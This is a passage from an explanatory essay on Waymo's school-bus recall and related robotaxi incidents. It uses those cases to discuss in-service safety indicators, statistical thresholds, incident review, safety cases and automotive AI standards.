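Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo fixed the fault with a software update, which it finished installing on 17 November, that stopped the software from ranking clearing the road above staying still for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

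Two sensible aims conflicted, and a change to a different part of the software altered which one took priority. A badly weighted reward or rules in the wrong order could produce the same behaviour. But the recall report does not specify whether a trained network or a handwritten rule set the priority, and no public evidence shows that a training objective caused the behaviour. The software change may not explain every incident. Most cars received the August release in mid-September, so any Atlanta incident from earlier in the summer must have had another cause.

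Incidents continued after the update. Austin's school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January.

One of the later incidents, in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, had a different cause. A bus stopped on a wide road to pick up students, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles then overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. The vehicle behind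 it followed. Nobody crashed, and the other five vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's.

The November update had changed the software's priorities, but it does not address wrong answers from a person. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating an incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March. According to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, the agency is also reviewing reports of vehicles in the city passing lowered railway crossing arms and of one driving the wrong way on a university campus.

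In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's reason for opening it, which was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

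### How strong the company's defence is

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT in December that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but he gave no rates. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't include those figures.

Human drivers also pass stopped buses. Besides the five vehicles in January, security videos described by Education Week (2026) show human drivers passing buses alongside automated cars. Comparing the two kinds of driver would require dividing each one's illegal passes by its encounters with stopped buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

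Seven months without a citation is better evidence of improvement than Peña's statement, though the summer holidays took up part of that time. A citation also requires somebody to record the incident and the police to act on it. Austin's buses had cameras aimed at passing traffic. The Los Angeles district told Education Week that it had no documented violations around its buses, which could mean that none occurred or that nobody recorded them.

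The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. By mid-January the two districts had reported a total of 30 illegal passes. Even if one pass in 100 hit a child, there would be about a 75% chance of no collisions in 30 passes. By the rule of three, 30 passes without a collision can only rule out a collision risk above about 10% per pass.

### Rolling stops and stalled cars

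Tesla deliberately programmed some of its cars to break a traffic law, whereas Waymo did not intend its cars to pass school buses. In a recall report of January 2022, Tesla told NHTSA that a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The feature worked only where every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and only if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no related crashes, and after meeting NHTSA officials it disabled the feature with a software update.

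Those cars would have passed verification because they did what their specification required, and the dispute was about the specification itself. Many people roll through empty junctions, and a slow roll harms nobody if the junction really is empty. But the car relies on its cameras to tell whether it is empty, and a full stop protects a cyclist the cameras miss.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers. Waymo suspended its service shortly before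 6 p.m.

Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" during the peak of the outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. SFCTA also describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and one car can stop several times.

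Waymo's representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco knew of three cases that directly affected its fire department, and SFCTA reports that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. The city warned that its records could not give a complete picture. Three is a small number compared with 1,593, but a 40-minute delay matters to a patient in an ambulance, however rare such delays are.

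A car that waits for confirmation is unlikely to hit anybody, so that evening would have looked safe in a crash count. Waymo could reduce the waiting by having its cars ask less often or its assistants answer faster. Either change could lead to a repeat of the error of 12 January, when a car drove past a bus because an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

### Indicators and thresholds

Fleet operators can look for such behaviour with in-service indicators, which are measurements they make during normal operation. Each indicator needs a suitable denominator and a threshold that triggers action.

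| Concern | Indicator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules | Passing a school bus while its stop arm is out | Encounters with stopped school buses |
| Traffic rules | Entering a junction without the required stop | Stop signs reached |
| Obstruction | Stops of two minutes or more that need outside help, and the length of each | Hours in service |
| Emergency access | Occasions when a crew has to wait for a car, go round it or move it, and the minutes lost | Encounters with emergency vehicles |
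| Remote assistance | Wrong answers, and the time each answer took | Questions sent |

Operators can use California's definition of a stoppage to measure obstruction, but it leaves out a car that blocks a fire engine for 110 seconds. That is one reason to measure emergency access separately. Another is that an operator can reduce the time lost to stops without reducing the number of stops. In March 2026, for example, a driverless car got in an ambulance's way after a shooting in Austin, and a police officer drove it into a parking garage within 90 seconds of arriving. A local campaigner told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the procedure the officer followed had not existed four years earlier.

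An operator should not rely only on its own cars to detect their mistakes. If a car fails to recognise a stop arm, it will drive past the bus and may also fail to log the event. Cameras on buses, dispatchers' records and later analysis of the car's recordings with different software can reveal cases that the car missed. On the day of the incident in Atlanta, Waymo's monitoring did catch a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. But a media report prompted NHTSA's investigation, and the school districts reported most of the publicly known cases.

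Thresholds have to allow for chance. Suppose a fleet meets 20,000 stopped buses a month, and its operator claims that it illegally passes no more than 1 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, it would average two illegal passes a month. If the operator sets the threshold at six, the fleet will reach it by chance in about 1.7% of months. If the true rate rises to 5 in 10,000, the fleet will average ten a month and reach the threshold in 93% of months. A lower threshold would catch smaller increases but cause more false alarms.

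Some events, such as passing a school bus while a child is crossing, call for a review regardless of the monthly accident total. Operators can also decide in advance what would make them suspend service. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to "stand down" once there is proof that its software keeps breaking a road rule. Criteria written before the first incident are harder to weaken than criteria a company chooses while it is losing fares.

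### Reviewing an incident and choosing a remedy

NHTSA's letter of 3 December is a good model for an incident review, although the agency wrote it to investigate a defect. The agency asks how Waymo learned of each incident, which software version the car was running, whether the car was within its operating domain and whether any part of the system was degraded. Where no crash occurred, it requests video from 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, along with the software's planned paths and its predictions of how others would move. It also requests any exchanges with remote assistants and the criteria for letting an assistant send a car past a stopped bus. For each incident, Waymo must also explain whether it restricted the car or the rest of the fleet afterwards, and why.

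The predicted movements matter because the same illegal pass can have several causes, each needing a different remedy. The car may not have detected the stop arm, may have detected it but prioritized something else, or may have followed bad advice.

| What the review finds | Remedy | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted behaviour scores higher on the objective than the wanted behaviour | Change the objective and train again | The new weights cause a different fault |
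| The rule is clear, the car can detect when it applies, and nothing should outweigh it | Add a constraint | The constraint clashes with another duty |
| The wanted behaviour scores higher, but the controller has not learned it | Train longer, or on more examples of the situation | Behaviour changes elsewhere as well |
| A person or procedure outside the controller failed | Change the procedure or the way the car uses the answer | Delays grow |
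| The cause is unknown, or the remedy is not ready | Restrict where or when the cars operate | Passengers lose the service, and pressure builds to resume |

Engineers can tell the first row from the third by scoring both behaviours on the objective, as described earlier. Outsiders cannot do this for the school-bus case because Waymo has not published an objective.

Staying still for a bus with its arm out is a good candidate for a constraint. In temporal logic, with $\Rightarrow$ meaning "implies", it is

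$$\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{arm out}\Rightarrow\neg\textit{passing})$$

Even this rule can cause a conflict. If an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting for a stopped school bus, the car may be unable to make way without passing the bus. Designers then need an exception, such as letting the car pass when a police officer directs it to, or a second rule that has the car pull aside without passing the bus.

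Waymo has restricted its cars' operations because of other faults. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned motorway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo limited motorway driving until it had improved how well the cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. This time the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, changed the priorities, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and resumed service on 25 June. According to NHTSA, Waymo had also tightened its weather limits earlier that spring while it developed a remedy for cars that could drive into floodwater.

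The restriction that Austin's schools requested would have cost Waymo more than a motorway restriction. A car that cannot use the motorway can still carry passengers on other streets, but the schools' restriction covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Koopman suggests that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars.

### Testing whether the fix worked

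The first test is to replay the recorded incidents with the new software. A fix must pass this test, but passing shows only that the software now handles those encounters. The second motorway fault appeared about a month after the first, in another city and partly for a different reason. Engineers therefore also need to test the software, together with the remote assistants, in new encounters that vary the road, the traffic and the position of the bus.

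Tests of a fix should also measure whatever the old behaviour was meant to achieve. Waymo built the features behind the school-bus fault so that its cars would not block buses. A fix that made cars wait too long after the stop arm folded away would reduce illegal passes but increase obstructions.

To show from service, with 95% confidence, that the rate of illegal passes is below 1 in 10,000 encounters, the imaginary fleet above needs about 30,000 encounters without one, which takes six weeks of school. Counting passes by calendar week can mislead, because schools close. Austin's district recorded 19 passes in about 13 weeks of school up to its November letter, and 5 more in the eight weeks to mid-January, when schools were closed for about three weeks. At the earlier rate, the five weeks of school would bring about 7 passes, and chance would produce 5 or fewer about one time in four. Counting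 all eight weeks would raise the expected number to about 12 and make 5 or fewer a one-in-40 result, so the update would appear to have helped. Neither calculation allows for any change in the number of Waymo cars in the city, which is another reason to count encounters with buses.

### From an indicator to a claim

An indicator needs a clear consequence, or its owner can explain away a rise. A safety case can supply that consequence. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top-level claim is broad, such as that the fleet is acceptably safe in Austin. Narrower claims together support it, and evidence supports each of those.

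The developer attaches an indicator to each narrow claim and sets a threshold that the fleet should almost never reach if the claim is true. A breach counts as a refutation, so the developer has to withdraw the claim, and the broad claim loses its support until somebody repairs the argument or the cars, or restricts the service. A single event is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but a breach refutes a claim about a rate only with the confidence built into the threshold, as with the 1.7% of months in the example above.

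Suppose the developer of the imaginary fleet claims that its cars illegally pass fewer than 10 in every 100,000 stopped school buses. A car turns on an internal flag when it recognises a school bus with its stop arm out. When it is unsure, it asks a remote assistant, and an answer of "No" turns the flag off.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Illegal passes per 100,000 buses |
|---|---|---|
| The car never passes while the flag is on | A proof about the planning software | 0 |
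| The car recognises the bus | 6 misses in 300,000 recorded encounters | 2 |
| Assistants answer correctly | The car asks about 1,000 of the buses, and assistants wrongly answer "No" to 0.5% of the questions | 5 |
| Total | | 7 |

The claim holds by a small margin. Its least reliable figure is the 0.5% in the third row, which may come from a quiet test room with clear pictures. If assistants are wrong 5% of the time on a busy morning, they alone cause 50 illegal passes per 100,000 buses, and the total is 52. Neither the proof nor the recognition tests would reveal the increase. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when somebody connects it to the requirements of the whole system.

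To keep the total below 10, assistants must be wrong less than 0.8% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence requires reviewing about 370 answers from normal service and finding no errors. Tracking the error rate as a separate indicator may reveal trouble before the count of illegal passes does. The developer could also change the design so that an assistant's "No" cannot turn off the flag while the car still detects an extended arm. More cars would then wait because of false detections, so the developer would also need to monitor the obstruction indicator.

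An update to one component can invalidate existing evidence about another that depends on it. Zheng and colleagues recommend recording each component's assumptions about the others and updating this record with each new version. Waymo's features for giving way to buses depended on predictions of other vehicles' behaviour. A written assumption that those predictions were reliable around stopped school buses would have given engineers a reason to retest the features when the August release changed the predictions.

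The indicators in a safety case can test only the claims it contains. If a developer never considered a citywide power cut, the safety case would have no claim about one and no indicator that could be breached. Reports from outside the company, such as a fire department's complaint, are useful even when they match no existing indicator, because they can reveal a missing claim.

### What the standards ask about the objective

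Three documents that guide developers in writing such arguments differ in how directly they ask for evidence that the objective is right.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as principal author, requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle. In the standard, a "safety performance indicator" is a measurement with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case, and developers are expected to keep monitoring these indicators after release. The standard doesn't set an acceptable accident rate. An assessor can ask why the developer's goals are the right ones, but the developer can answer with evidence about how the vehicle behaves, without presenting the reward formula.

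AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers the learned component in six stages, from defining its role to putting it into service. In the second stage, developers translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component and must show that the translation is valid. This stage comes closest to requiring evidence about the objective. However, AMLAS starts from the system's requirements, so a mistake in those would carry through. It is also designed for systems that learn from labelled examples, which have no reward to examine. York researchers proposed a version for reinforcement learning in 2025.

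ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, refine them as they find weaknesses, and argue that the finished system meets them. It is used alongside ISO 21448, the standard on design shortcomings. Like AMLAS, it covers whether the requirements are right and whether the system meets them, and it lets developers choose the training objective.

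All three require some evidence that the developer has chosen the right objective, but none prescribes a test of the reward, such as calculating its indifference point. Such a test would be useful because testers can examine a controller's behaviour only in the situations they try, and the reward gives some indication of what it will do in others. The argument against prescribing one is that a good reward does not guarantee a good policy, and Gigaflow's policy drove safely in simulation despite a lenient reward. However, calculating the indifference point takes an afternoon at most, and a developer could include the result in the safety case as evidence for a claim about how the controller weighs a collision against a delay.
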